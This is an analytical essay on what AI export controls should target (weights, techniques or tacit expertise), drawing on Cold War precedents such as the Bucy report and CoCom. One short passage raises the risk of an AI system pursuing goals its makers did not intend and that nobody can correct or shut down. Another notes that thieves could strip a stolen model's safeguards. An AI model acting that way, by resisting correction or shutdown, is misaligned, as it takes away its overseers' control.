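# Know-how or artifacts: what AI controls should target, in light of Cold War export control reform

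## Three things a control can target: artifacts, techniques and tacit expertise

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods or knowledge abroad without a government's permission. The United States had no such law for peacetime before 1940, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. Congress passed one that year as a temporary measure and kept renewing it through the Cold War. Governments now apply export controls to artificial intelligence, which requires them to decide what to restrict. AI laboratories face the same decision when they choose what to secure.

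Developing an advanced language model involves artifacts, techniques and tacit expertise. The artifact is a file of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that let whoever holds them run the model. The techniques are the methods that produced the file, including how the staff filtered and mixed the training text, in what order they trained on it, and which settings kept the process stable. Most of this is written down in code and documents, or could be. The tacit expertise is what the staff can do but have never written down, such as seeing from the shape of a training curve that a run costing millions of dollars is going wrong, and guessing why.

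Governments have already tried to control more than one of these. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing at the US Commerce Department, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Since early 2026 China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting that the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA relayed in *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). American officials faced a similar choice in the 1970s over computers, jet engines and semiconductors, and in 1976 a Pentagon task force under the industrialist J. Fred Bucy advised them to control know-how and lift controls on most products.

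### The three targets and their borders

An artifact is a finished thing that people can use without knowing how to make it, such as a computer, a chip or a file of weights. Know-how is the detailed knowledge of how to design and make something, and it comes in two forms. Technique is know-how that people can write down or explain, such as a training method or a recipe for preparing data. Tacit expertise is the skill and judgement that people and teams gain by practice and cannot fully write down.

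Weights fit the definition of an artifact unusually well. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the weights as the end product of that spending. A thief who copies the file gets the result without repeating the work. Know-how is more dispersed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It finds them scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be picked up in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The term covers both technique and tacit expertise, which makes sense for a security officer, who has to guard both. A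 regulator needs to separate them, because it is far easier to forbid a company to hand over a document than to forbid an engineer to use skills gained through experience.

Some items are hard to classify, especially source code. American regulations, as reproduced in Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99*, define it as a convenient expression of processes that a programming system can turn into a form a machine can execute. A person can therefore learn a method by reading a training program, or run the program without learning anything. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on American free speech cases that address this dual nature. It argues that weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form to which a federal appeals court declined to extend First Amendment protection, whereas training algorithms, which humans write and refine, are probably protected. On this view, training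 code belongs with technique, which seems right because its main value lies in making further models and showing others how to do so. A program that only runs a finished model is closer to an artifact.

A training data set is an artifact, because a developer can train on the finished file without knowing how anyone compiled it, though its chief use is to make another artifact. The method of compiling it, such as which pages the compilers discarded and in what proportions they mixed the rest, is technique. The distinction is not sharp here, since a skilled reader can recover part of the method by inspecting the file. BIS groups data sets differently. Its rule on published material lists a "computer-readable dataset" with formulas and algorithms, as a representation of knowledge.

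A laboratory notebook of failed runs is the hardest item to classify. It counts as technique because it is written down, and a spy could photograph it in minutes. Yet it contains no recipe. It records which settings made training collapse and which data made the model worse, and knowing what not to try is a good part of an experienced team's advantage over a new one. Writing down tacit expertise turns part of it into technique, so the border between the two shifts whenever someone documents what they know. The written version is incomplete, and an entry like "unstable after second data change, rolled back" means much more to its author than to a stranger.

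### List, threshold, licence, penalty

Every export control relies on a control list, the official list of items that nobody may export without a licence. In 1987, the National Academies described the American list for civilian goods with military uses as 128 pages long, with 240 entries in categories from metalworking machinery to rubber. Some entries were "baskets" for items the others had missed. The more precise ones contained a threshold, the performance figure above which the control applies. One covered pulse modulators, devices that deliver short bursts of electric power, if their peak power exceeded 20 megawatts and they met other criteria. Current rules also use thresholds. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

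Thresholds are appealing because the exporter, the licensing officer and the customs inspector can all check them against a data sheet. A training method has no quantity like wattage on which to set a threshold, so an official can only describe it in words. The description will tend either to reveal part of the method or to be so broad that it covers much of the field.

The government applied the list through export licences. In 1987 exporters could usually use a general licence, which required no application, if their goods were of low sensitivity or small value, or were going to a friendly country. For more sensitive shipments, a firm had to apply to the Commerce Department for a validated licence, which typically allowed it to send a stated quantity to a single recipient over two years. The United States also claimed authority over the goods after their sale, so a foreign buyer might have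 to apply to Washington before reselling them elsewhere.

The U.S. *Export Administration Act of 1979* set a maximum prison sentence of five years for knowingly breaking the rules and ten for a wilful export in the knowledge that it would benefit a restricted country. By 1987 a company risked a fine of $1 million or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater, for each wilful violation. The Commerce Department could also bar a firm from exporting altogether and publish its name, and anyone who then joined it in an export risked the same penalties. For a company that depended on foreign sales, this may well have been the bigger threat. China's border rules of September 2026 contain a penalty suited to controlling tacit expertise. A citizen who breaks the rules on technology exports in a way that endangers industrial or technological security may be barred from leaving the country,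 as the Associated Press reported in *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026).

### Goods, technology and deemed exports

The 1979 Act already distinguished goods from the knowledge of how to make them. Congress defined a "good" as any article, material, supply or manufactured product, including inspection and test equipment but excluding technical data. "Technology" meant the information and know-how that people can use to design, produce, manufacture, utilize or reconstruct goods, "but not the goods themselves". The Act also called for special emphasis on controlling exports of technology, and of goods that contribute significantly to its transfer, a clause that plainly reflects Bucy's influence.

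This legal line does not quite match the one between artifacts and know-how. The statute classed computer software as technology, so a file of model weights would probably have counted as technology had one existed in 1979, even though its holder can use it without knowing how it was trained. Anyone who cites the Act as a precedent for controlling "technology" in AI should say whether they mean artifacts or know-how.

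Congress widened the definition in 1985. The new wording, reproduced in Justia's copy of the US Code, covered know-how in tangible form, such as blueprints and prototypes, and in intangible form, such as training or technical services. The regulations of the time went further. According to the National Academies, an "export" of technical data included a conversation with a foreigner, a foreigner's visual inspection of American equipment, and the use abroad of personal knowledge or experience acquired in the United States. That last item covered tacit expertise, at least on paper. In practice the rules were looser than they sound, because a general licence let firms send most of their unpublished technical data to non-Communist countries without seeking approval.

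Congress repealed nearly all of the 1979 Act in 2018, but the distinction survives in the regulations. They now define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, including information conveyed by oral communication or visual inspection. In most fields, this covers what a person tells or shows others but not the person's skill itself. In a few fields, BIS also regulates the work itself. Its rules on certain activities connected with nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons apply to American citizens and residents anywhere in the world.

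US export controls can apply to knowledge that never crosses a border. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a chip firm in Texas hires an engineer on a temporary visa and a colleague shows the engineer a controlled process, the firm has exported that process. It needs a licence if sending the same information to the engineer's home country would require one. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. It also excludes object code, presumably because object code lets its holder run a program but reveals little about how it was built.

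The regulations have large exemptions. They do not cover technology that its owner has published without restriction (with a few exceptions) or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, BIS may regulate it. A commercial laboratory's unpublished training method is therefore eligible for control, though publishing it in a conference paper would generally exempt it.

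### CoCom

A licence requirement in one country achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from another. The 1979 Act told the president not to control items that were freely available abroad in comparable quality and significant quantity, unless leaving them uncontrolled would harm national security or foreign policy. To get other supplier countries to restrict exports too, the United States relied on CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls.

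*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, gives the fullest account of CoCom. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland did not join but cooperated informally, which mattered because both could supply some of the controlled items.

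The committee kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Nearly all the disputes were about the industrial list, which covered "dual-use" items. These were nominally civilian products with military potential, such as computers and air traffic control equipment. The strictest part of the list named goods that members agreed not to sell to Communist countries without the committee's permission. Members could sell other goods up to a set quantity, and still others freely as long as the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them.

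CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members had probably never even signed a written understanding, and West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that it would collapse if anyone tried to make it formal. Since decisions were not legally binding, they had to be unanimous, so a single government could block an ally's sale or keep an item off the list. In practice, members usually approved requests for exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and turned down 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The United States itself made 419 of the requests. A government that could not accept a refusal could invoke its national interest and export anyway, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years.

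### Keeping a lead and preventing harm

The 1979 Act allowed controls on exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security. That test concerns the relative strength of states, which suited a contest between two blocs, but it does not distinguish between two purposes that need to be kept separate in AI.

A control can serve advantage, by keeping one country ahead of another, or safety, by preventing a dangerous capability from doing damage in anyone's hands, including those of the country that imposes the control. Success at preserving advantage is measured by lead time, which is how long a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. Delaying a rival by two years is a good result by that measure, but it improves safety only to the extent that people use the time to reduce the danger.

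Theft of model weights harms both a country's technological lead and public safety, which is one reason the two aims are so easy to confuse. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival state with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, and that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. If the aim is to protect a lead, it is reasonable to stop controlling a method once its owner has published it, because the lead is already gone. But that exemption lets through the worst case for safety, in which a dangerous method is available to everyone. The deemed export rule also favors protecting a lead over safety, since it does not cover what an American extremist learns from an American laboratory. Regulators have written rules differently when they were concerned about harm by individuals. BIS keeps its authority over certain files for making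 a firearm even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

Advantage can also be purely commercial, with no benefit to security. French officials complained in 1979 that CoCom members would veto an ally's sale of an advanced product until their own industry had developed it, and then drop their objections.

One safety concern is that small groups, from criminals to terrorists, might use a capable model for cyberattacks or for help with a biological weapon. Most could run such a model even though they could never train one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists amateur hackers as well as states among those who might want to steal closed weights, and notes that thieves would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful. It reports no known, publicly confirmed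 case of such a theft as of December 2025.

States might misuse AI for war, sabotage or repression. They can pay for their own chips and staff, so a stolen file would mainly save them time rather than give them something they couldn't get otherwise. The goals of safety and competitive advantage overlap most for states, because a government that a country fears is often also a rival it wants to stay ahead of.

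The remaining danger is that someone builds a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that nobody can correct or shut down. This could happen without malice or theft, whether the developer is a follower using borrowed techniques or the leader using its own. An export licence controls where something goes, so it does not stop a domestic developer from making this mistake.

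## The Bucy report's argument for controlling know-how

The Pentagon's director of research asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of technical advisers, for a study. A Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, executive vice president of the chip maker Texas Instruments, delivered the board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, better known as the Bucy report, on 4 February 1976. The task force's one worry was that Communist states would catch up with American military technology.

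Détente, the relaxation of tension between Washington and Moscow, had opened trade with the Communist bloc. The task force believed that the bloc's buyers now wanted manufacturing know-how more than finished goods, and that American licensing had not adjusted. The Commerce Department received more than 200 applications for validated licences a day. Only 20 to 25 of these concerned Communist countries, and officials processed about a third of those within three weeks. Officials gave a routine sale of goods as much attention as a contract to teach a foreign factory how to make such goods, so routine sales took up most of their time.

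Six of the fifteen task force members came from industry and nine from government, including the CIA and the White House. Four subcommittees did the detailed work, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (mainly computer chips). Of their 29 members, 24 came from companies, including Boeing, Lockheed, Hewlett-Packard and Intel, which sent Gordon Moore. The subcommittees came to nearly the same conclusions after each had surveyed its industry in the United States, Europe and East Asia, judged what the Communist countries could already make, and reviewed how technology reached those countries.

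Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A country gains capability by mastering design and manufacture, not by owning products.
2. Products seldom reveal how their makers designed and manufactured them.
3. Know-how passes mainly by active transfer, meaning sustained teaching and contact, so its owner can withhold it.
4. Nobody can take know-how back once they have released it.
5. Officials, with help from industry, can identify the few technologies that matter.
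6. The government should therefore guard know-how and keystone equipment, and free most products.

Bucy put the conclusion most strongly in his covering memorandum, where he asked for controls that would "focus wholly on technology and not end products of technology", except for critical items of direct military significance.

### Owning a product and knowing how to make it

The jet engine subcommittee found the valuable know-how in design and development, because the underlying science was largely public, while the chip subcommittee found it in manufacturing. The airframe and instrument subcommittees used phrases like "corporate memory" for an organization's collective experience, which is close to tacit expertise. All four agreed that the essence of their technology was "the detail of how to do things", and that this detail mattered far more to a country's strength than applied research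 did.

Arms buyers behaved as if they agreed with the Bucy report that know-how mattered more than finished products. In *The Control of Military Electronics Manufacturing Technology*, Naviaux (1983), a Marine reserve colonel with five years' experience of transfer decisions, reported that Japan often paid two to three times the purchase price of a weapon system to build it under licence. Japan would have had little reason to pay so much if it could have learned the same things by taking a finished weapon apart, although some of the money also bought independence in maintenance and spare parts.

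The task force held that reverse engineering, or working out from a finished product how someone made it, was rarely an effective way to discover *current* design and manufacturing technology. A jet engine's manuals, for example, contain know-how, but it dates from when the engine was designed. Officials could therefore judge a product simply by what it let the buyer do, which the task force called its "intrinsic utility".

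The main evidence against this comes from the CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). After the Second World War, the Soviets copied an entire American bomber and produced it as the Tu-4. From 1969, Soviet and East European engineers built the Ryad series of computers, patterned on IBM's 360 and 370 machines. They also made direct copies of Western minicomputers.

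The Ryad case is only partly a counterexample. Following IBM spared the designers a great deal of labor and the risk of choosing a design that would not work. But the CIA also wrote that problems in fabrication, production and software had long held Soviet computing back. Copying a machine's design had not given them the know-how to manufacture it. The task force's premise seems sound for manufacturing but shakier for design. It would be weaker still for a product that a rival can learn from just by using it, which may be true of an AI model.

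The task force made a large exception for computers. It wrote that the mere presence of big installations transferred software know-how and trained programmers and technicians, whom a government could later move to military work. If so, buyers of one of the period's most important products did gain some know-how from the product alone.

The CIA's account also warrants caution. In it, the CIA often infers copying from resemblance. For example, it judges that similarities between American and Soviet missile silos "very likely" came from stolen documents. The account also appeared while the Reagan administration was pressing for tighter controls.

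### Active transfer

The subcommittees described active transfer as an exchange that goes on for years, in which the recipient asks for specific information, applies it, runs into something new and asks again, until it can do the work alone. An extreme case is the turnkey factory, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run. At a trade exhibit, by contrast, the visitor sees only what the exhibitor has already made public.

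Between these ends the task force ranked 17 mechanisms, with a rating from each of the four industries.

| Ratings by the four industries | Mechanisms, most effective first |
|---|---|
| High in all four | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with ongoing contact |
| High in three, no rating in one | Training in high-technology areas |
| Medium to high | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how |
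| Mostly low to medium | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
| Low in all four | Licences without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The task force recommended tight control at the top of the ranking and decontrol at the bottom. Licences appear in three places in the ranking, which shows why the task force told officials to look past the name of a deal. A bare patent licence permits a company to make something but does not teach it how. Often the licensee had already developed the product independently, and the patent holder demanded a licence only after seeing the product on the market.

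The ranking was expert judgement. The Bucy report called it "obviously arbitrary" and warned against treating it as quantitative, but described the close agreement among the four subcommittees as significant. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters were mostly executives of similar firms, with experience of the same kinds of deals, and could easily have shared the same blind spots. They published no measurements of what any recipient had learned.

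How much a recipient learns also depends on the recipient. The task force listed three conditions: a clear, funded goal, competent people directly involved, and an industry able to supply parts and equipment. It believed that Russia and Eastern Europe met all three. However, *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981), a RAND study of Soviet technology policy, found that the Soviets learned well from foreign technology where their skills were already high, notably in the military sectors, but poorly in the lagging sectors where they concentrated their imports. Those imports had not visibly improved their ability to innovate.

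This result weakens the general claim that teaching confers capability, but it also gives the Pentagon a reason to worry about the sectors it cared about most. Naviaux, who knew of Gustafson's doubts, replied that nobody really questioned the need to protect direct military technology. That is a fair answer for weapons, but it does not justify guarding know-how across civilian industry.

### Owners who sold and allies who could not refuse

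The argument assumes both that know-how is hard to pass on and that its owners will refuse to pass it on, but the task force had evidence that many would not refuse. In three of the four industries, it found a consistent pattern of companies selling know-how that their competitors considered proprietary. Some wanted exclusive access to a state-controlled market, and others needed the cash. Jet engines were the exception, because the industry had few suppliers, long development times and high capital costs, but a recent incident had made the task force doubt that this industry was different.

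Naviaux found the same temptation in sales of weapons to friendly governments. Employees of the two firms transferred manufacturing know-how by working closely together over a long period, so sellers were unlikely to give it away by accident. They chose to share it for early payment and good margins, despite the risk of creating a foreign competitor.

Bucy's group saw this as a reason for government to step in, and it is a good one, since a single willing seller can undo the restraint of all the others. But that seller might be in another country. The task force reported that some CoCom members could legally control products but not technical data. A shift from products to know-how would therefore have required those governments to replace some controls they could enforce with controls they had no power to impose.

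The Bucy report recommended that the United States keep the most critical know-how within its own borders and cut off further know-how to any ally that let such technology reach a Communist country. Neutral states such as Sweden and Switzerland should receive only what Washington would be willing to give Communist countries directly. These rules might have worked for know-how that only Americans had. But the task force acknowledged that the United States was no longer the sole source of high technology, and the threat to withhold American know-how would have done little to deter a European firm from selling its own.

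### Espionage

The task force looked only at transfers through industrial firms and did not examine spying. It wanted further study of scientific exchanges between governments, American consultants working for Communist countries, and the training of those countries' citizens in American laboratories.

This was a serious omission if the CIA's account is roughly right. According to the agency, Soviet intelligence and its East European partners obtained the overwhelming majority of the militarily significant technology that reached the Soviet Union. They had several thousand officers collecting it. Soviet and East European owners also controlled more than 20 firms chartered in the United States and, in the late 1970s, more than 300 in Western Europe. These firms could buy equipment and approach people under commercial cover.

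The case of William Holden Bell, a radar engineer at a California defense company, shows how little active transfer a spy might need. Bell was short of money, and a neighbor who befriended him was a Polish intelligence officer working as an executive of a Polish-owned trading firm. Over three years Bell passed him microfilm of more than 20 highly classified reports for about $110,000. The reports covered the F-15's radar, the Patriot missile and a quiet radar for the Stealth bomber, among other systems. The CIA expected the documents to save the Polish and Soviet governments hundreds of millions of dollars in research, because their engineers could work from proven designs.

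Soviet spies also sought manufacturing knowledge. The CIA dated a growing emphasis on it to the mid-1970s, when Bucy's group was finishing its work. Soviet planners seem to have shared the task force's view of what was valuable, but they could use espionage to get it without the owner's consent.

The premise that an owner can withhold know-how therefore fails for written technique, which anyone can take by photographing a document, but holds up better for tacit expertise, which Bell could not have put on microfilm. Stolen documents were most useful to engineers who were already skilled, but Gustafson's finding suggests that the Soviet military sectors had plenty of them. An export licence cannot prevent such theft, so guarding know-how also requires counterintelligence and security inside companies.

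The scale of the legal trade in know-how was disputed. Jonathan Bingham, who chaired a House subcommittee on trade, told the *Baltimore Sun* in January 1982 that the administration had overstated the problem, especially the role of over-the-counter sales of know-how. If Bingham was right, Bucy had concentrated on one of the smaller channels through which technology was leaking.

### Keystone equipment

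The task force still put one class of artifact, which it called keystone equipment, near the top of its list. This is the one specialised machine that a production line needs to make the strategic product, when the rest of the line may be general-purpose machines that anyone can buy. The task force thought that computer-controlled machines for processing, inspection and testing often qualified.

A keystone machine may teach its buyer nothing, but it lets a factory that already has the other machines and skills start producing in quantity. The ranking does not capture this effect because it measured how much a transaction teaches, so processing equipment sold without know-how scored mostly low. The effect of keystone machines greatly qualifies the claim that capability comes from mastery, because a country that lacks only one machine can buy the capability.

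The CIA's best example is a set of grinding machines. Accurate missile guidance depends on small, precise, high-speed bearings, which Soviet industry made badly through the 1960s. In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought American precision grinders and could then make such bearings in volume. The agency linked the purchase to a marked improvement in Soviet missile accuracy.

The case for a keystone control is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect American embargo would have delayed the Soviets and raised their expenses without denying them the bearings. The CIA noted that several other countries sold similar machines, though with lower output, and that a few machines from any of these suppliers would have met the missile designers' needs. It added that the Soviets could probably have used their own grinders, over a longer period, by throwing away an abnormally large share of the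 bearings. To deny them the bearings for long, Washington would have needed every foreign supplier to join the embargo, and the waste would have had to be more than Soviet factories could accept.

Semiconductor equipment is a harder case for the task force's argument. The Soviet bloc used dummy companies and other illegal means to acquire hundreds of pieces of Western equipment, covering every stage of chipmaking from preparing silicon wafers to testing finished chips. The CIA estimated that this equipment and the accompanying know-how, if combined, could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics. That condition matters because a country can own a factory's equipment without being able to run the factory. Still, the agency judged that the Soviets could not have reached their existing level without Western technology, and much of what they acquired was hardware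 that no Western firm had agreed to teach them to use. An official who followed the task force's ranking and paid little attention to equipment without know-how might have missed a large part of these acquisitions.

### Irreversible release and lead time

Bucy's task force emphasized that know-how cannot be recalled, though a government usually cannot recall a machine either. In the task force's view, know-how differs from a machine because it gives the recipient a base for further advances, whereas a machine wears out and needs spare parts. The case for controlling know-how therefore depends on how well the recipient can build on what it learns, and Gustafson found that Soviet industry often could not do so.

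The task force wanted to preserve America's lead time, which it called "extremely perishable", rather than keep know-how from the Communist countries for ever, because know-how loses value as the field moves on. It said officials should estimate lead time by comparing American technology with the other country's current manufacturing practice and considering how fast that country was improving. A country with reasonable industry and research would advance at a moderate pace unaided, but much faster if it were actively taught.

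The task force then distinguished evolutionary from revolutionary advances. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that come from practising a technology daily. Revolutionary advances are large departures from current practice, and a country may be unable to match one through small improvements even after years of work.

For evolutionary advances, the gap narrows whatever the leader does, since the follower makes its own improvements and picks up knowledge as it spreads. The sensible policy is to wait to sell until the gap is small. Selling an American process gives away very little if a Soviet factory would reach it unaided within a few months, but much more if the factory is many years behind. For revolutionary advances, the task force recommended denying every key element. It thought this practical because few people understand a breakthrough at first, its owners know that it is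 valuable, and a rival may lack experience in the technology behind it.

The line between evolutionary and revolutionary advances is blurry. The task force conceded that transferring enough evolutionary improvements at once would act like a revolutionary jump for the recipient. Officials therefore have to estimate how much time a transfer would save, whichever kind of progress produced the gap. The task force's graphs of capability against "experience or time" had no numbers, and it offered no method for estimating the time saved in an actual case. It also admitted that revolutionary advances are unpredictable, so officials could hardly list them in advance.

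The Bucy report concluded that export controls work best on rapidly changing technologies, but gave little explicit reasoning for this. Presumably, a year's delay leaves the follower further behind when the leader is advancing quickly, and leaked knowledge is soon outdated. In a slow-moving field, the follower would catch up during the delay.

This argument has some merit if the leader keeps advancing. The task force recognized this condition and recommended sustained research and development alongside controls. But rapid change also makes officials' job harder, because they have to know which technology is current to decide what to withhold. The argument also concerns keeping a lead rather than safety.

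### Promises about end use

Under the rules of the time, a buyer could often get a product with military uses by promising to use it for civilian purposes. The task force wanted officials to stop relying on these end-use statements. It was almost as doubtful about "safeguards", the inspections and maintenance conditions that sometimes came with a sale.

The Bucy report had practical reasons for doubting safeguards. For small and medium computers, a safeguard might amount to an occasional visit by the seller's representative. For large ones, the seller had to keep staff on site and submit a detailed monthly account of how the customer used the machine. The firm was supposed to report violations by its own customer, which gave it a reason to overlook them. Its employees abroad also lacked diplomatic protection if they annoyed the host government. When Washington learned of a violation, the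 penalties were mild. Inspectors also could not stop engineers from applying what they learned on civilian projects to military ones.

Later events supported this skepticism. Western firms sold more than $1.5 billion of automotive production equipment and technology to the Soviet Union's Kama truck plant, and by the early 1980s Soviet forces in Afghanistan were using Kama trucks. The Soviet Union also bought two floating drydocks for civilian use. According to the CIA, it sent one to its Pacific fleet in 1978 and the other to its northern fleet in 1981, where they were the only drydocks able to service its new aircraft carriers.

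Bucy proposed judging a product by what it could do, instead of what the buyer said it would do. That test would have shown an official that the drydocks could hold warships. But it could also catch many ordinary goods, since a truck can carry soldiers and almost any computer can help design a weapon. The test therefore conflicts with the promise to decontrol most products, and how many are decontrolled depends on how much military usefulness officials will tolerate. William Root, who directed the State Department's office of East-West trade, saw a related danger in 1982. He told the *Baltimore Sun* that if any trade that freed resources for military production was unacceptable, the logic led to a total embargo.

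### Finding the few technologies that matter

The plan depended on officials knowing what to guard. The task force suggested five questions for screening applications:

- Is the product itself of significant military use?
- Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability?
- Does the deal involve active steps to transfer technology?
- Would it convey technology in a form useful for design or manufacturing?
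- Is the technology changing quickly?

Committees of specialists from government and industry would identify the key elements of each important technology and keep their findings up to date. With clear criteria and initial screening by computer, the government might answer 90 percent of applications within ten days.

The least tested part of the Bucy report's argument was the claim that critical know-how could be put on a short, usable list. The Pentagon had asked for a list of all the technologies that needed the greatest protection, but the task force chose not to attempt one. It studied four industries and stated its belief that studying others would not change its basic findings. That may be true of the general principles, but the best way to find out whether anyone could draw up such a list would have been to try, as the Pentagon later did with its list of militarily critical technologies.

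Critics objected early on that the Pentagon knew too little about current industrial practice in the Communist countries, and even in other Western ones, to say which know-how would make a difference. They also feared that it would hurt American sales by listing items that were already obsolete or that no ally controlled. The CIA wrote in 1982 that Soviet needs extended to almost every area of weapons technology and related manufacturing equipment, which suggests that the list would not be short.

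Naviaux also found reasons to worry about the officials involved. About a third of those he approached in key government posts refused to be interviewed. Some said they were too new to the job to have any expertise, and others said they were only administrators. He also described a licence application for manufacturing technology that went to the wrong military service by mistake. That service approved it, though the right one would probably have denied it. The committees of specialists that Bucy wanted might have reduced such errors, but the specialists would have come largely from the companies whose exports were at stake.

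### Whose interests, and what defenders answered

The same conflict of interest applies to the report itself. Its recommendations would have helped companies that sold computers, instruments and aircraft abroad. Limits on know-how could also have helped an established firm by stopping a struggling competitor from selling the industry's methods to a new foreign rival. The argument may still be right, and the Pentagon and CIA members had different interests, but the agreement among the subcommittees should count for less than agreement among people with nothing to sell.

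*Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (Daniels and Krige, 2022), the main history of these controls, devotes a chapter to the report. The historian Alex Wellerstein, reviewing the book in *Roundtable XXIV-8* (Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022), praised the chapter but wanted to know how the task force had arrived at its idea of technology and whose interests the result served. The published documents leave both questions open. Stefan Link, another reviewer, pointed out that by 1983 semiconductor executives were attacking the whole system of export controls. A better-designed system was therefore not enough to satisfy the chip industry for long, whatever it had wanted in 1976.

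Critics disagreed about which half of the plan was mistaken. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) described the main positions in the wider debate. Advocates of more trade thought strict controls unworkable because so much comparable technology was available abroad. They preferred to sell freely and stay ahead through research. Hardliners thought that even passive exchanges could erode Western advantages over time, a view that contradicts Bucy's case for freeing them. A middle group thought a Communist country could eventually acquire any item it wanted badly enough, so controls succeeded if they made acquisition slower or costlier.

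Bucy's defenders could accept much of what the middle group said. The task force had acknowledged that some undesirable technology would get through under its plan. It argued that an overworked licensing office would do better to examine a few dangerous transactions thoroughly than to examine everything badly. It also expected a shorter list to win more cooperation from allies who wanted to trade. In a later article, *Strategic technology transfer to the Soviet Union*, Bucy restated the central distinction between products and the know-how needed to make them.

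This case for setting priorities is stronger than the case that owners can keep know-how to themselves. A government with too few experts has to choose what to examine, even if spies are also stealing documents. But the argument supports making know-how the priority only if licensing officials can control it, and the task force's own evidence on corporate sales and allied laws gave reasons to doubt that they could.

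The report was nonetheless influential. In *Technology Transfer in a Changing National Security Environment*, Finkler, Boezer and colleagues (1990) called it a landmark and said its emphasis on production processes had guided how export controls evolved from then on. They also thought that controls could slow the flow of advanced technology to a determined adversary but not block it. Replying to their reviewers, Daniels and Krige compared export controls to a leaky bucket and said that nobody could say with certainty how effective they had been, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have acquired without them.

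## How the product list and the know-how list were maintained

The Bucy report proposed replacing most controls on products with controls on a small amount of know-how. Instead, CoCom kept its product list until it closed in 1994, and from 1980 the Pentagon compiled a separate list of know-how and keystone equipment, the Militarily Critical Technologies List. Comparing the two is a little unfair, because CoCom's members used their list to stop exports, while the Pentagon's was only advice to the officials who wrote the American control list. But maintaining either list meant deciding what belonged on it, describing each item, and removing items that no longer mattered.

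### CoCom's list and its reviews

CoCom's members reviewed their list in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1974–75, and were reviewing it again in 1979, when *Multilateral Export Control Policy* appeared. They published neither the list nor their reasons for changing it. Outsiders could still reconstruct most of it because some members published almost identical national lists, and the American one marked which items CoCom also controlled. The scholars Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre used national lists and private interviews to estimate how many items were under embargo.

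| Date | Items on the embargo list | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | – |
| January 1952 | 285 | +199 |
| March 1954 | 265 | −20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | −95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | +43 |
| September 1972 | 151 | −10 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −2 |

The big changes to the list followed politics more than technology. The list more than tripled by 1952, with the Korean War under way. After the fighting stopped, it lost 95 items in five months of 1954 and another 63 in 1958, which was too fast to be explained by technologies becoming harmless. European members wanted to cut the list to a minimum so that they could trade with the East, and the easing of tension helped them get these cuts. After the mid-1960s, the number of items barely changed.

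The number of items on the product list could stay stable while their descriptions changed a good deal, so it is a weak measure of how strict the list was. Each item was a class of equipment with a description of which machines it covered, and rewriting one description could free more trade than deleting several obscure entries. In 1978 the Carter administration told Congress that a review now deleted a few items and added a few, and that most of the changes modernized the technical descriptions.

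Governments had to propose additions and deletions at least four months before a review began. Any member could answer with a counterproposal, preferably 45 to 60 days before the start. The review took two rounds, the first of which produced a draft of everything the members had agreed on. A government could then seek to revise an item in the draft only if another government agreed, though it could also suggest changes to make the items more consistent with one another. The new list took effect 60 days after all the members accepted the draft.

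In Washington the State Department led the preparations, and groups of technical specialists from several agencies studied each item. They looked at who could make it in the United States, allied and neutral countries, and the Communist bloc. They also considered its military and civilian uses, whether a buyer could substitute something else, and how fast progress was changing its use. By 1979 they also had instructions to judge whether someone could extract the technology from the product, and to identify critical technologies and keystone equipment, so Bucy's ideas were already being used to maintain the product list before the know-how list existed.

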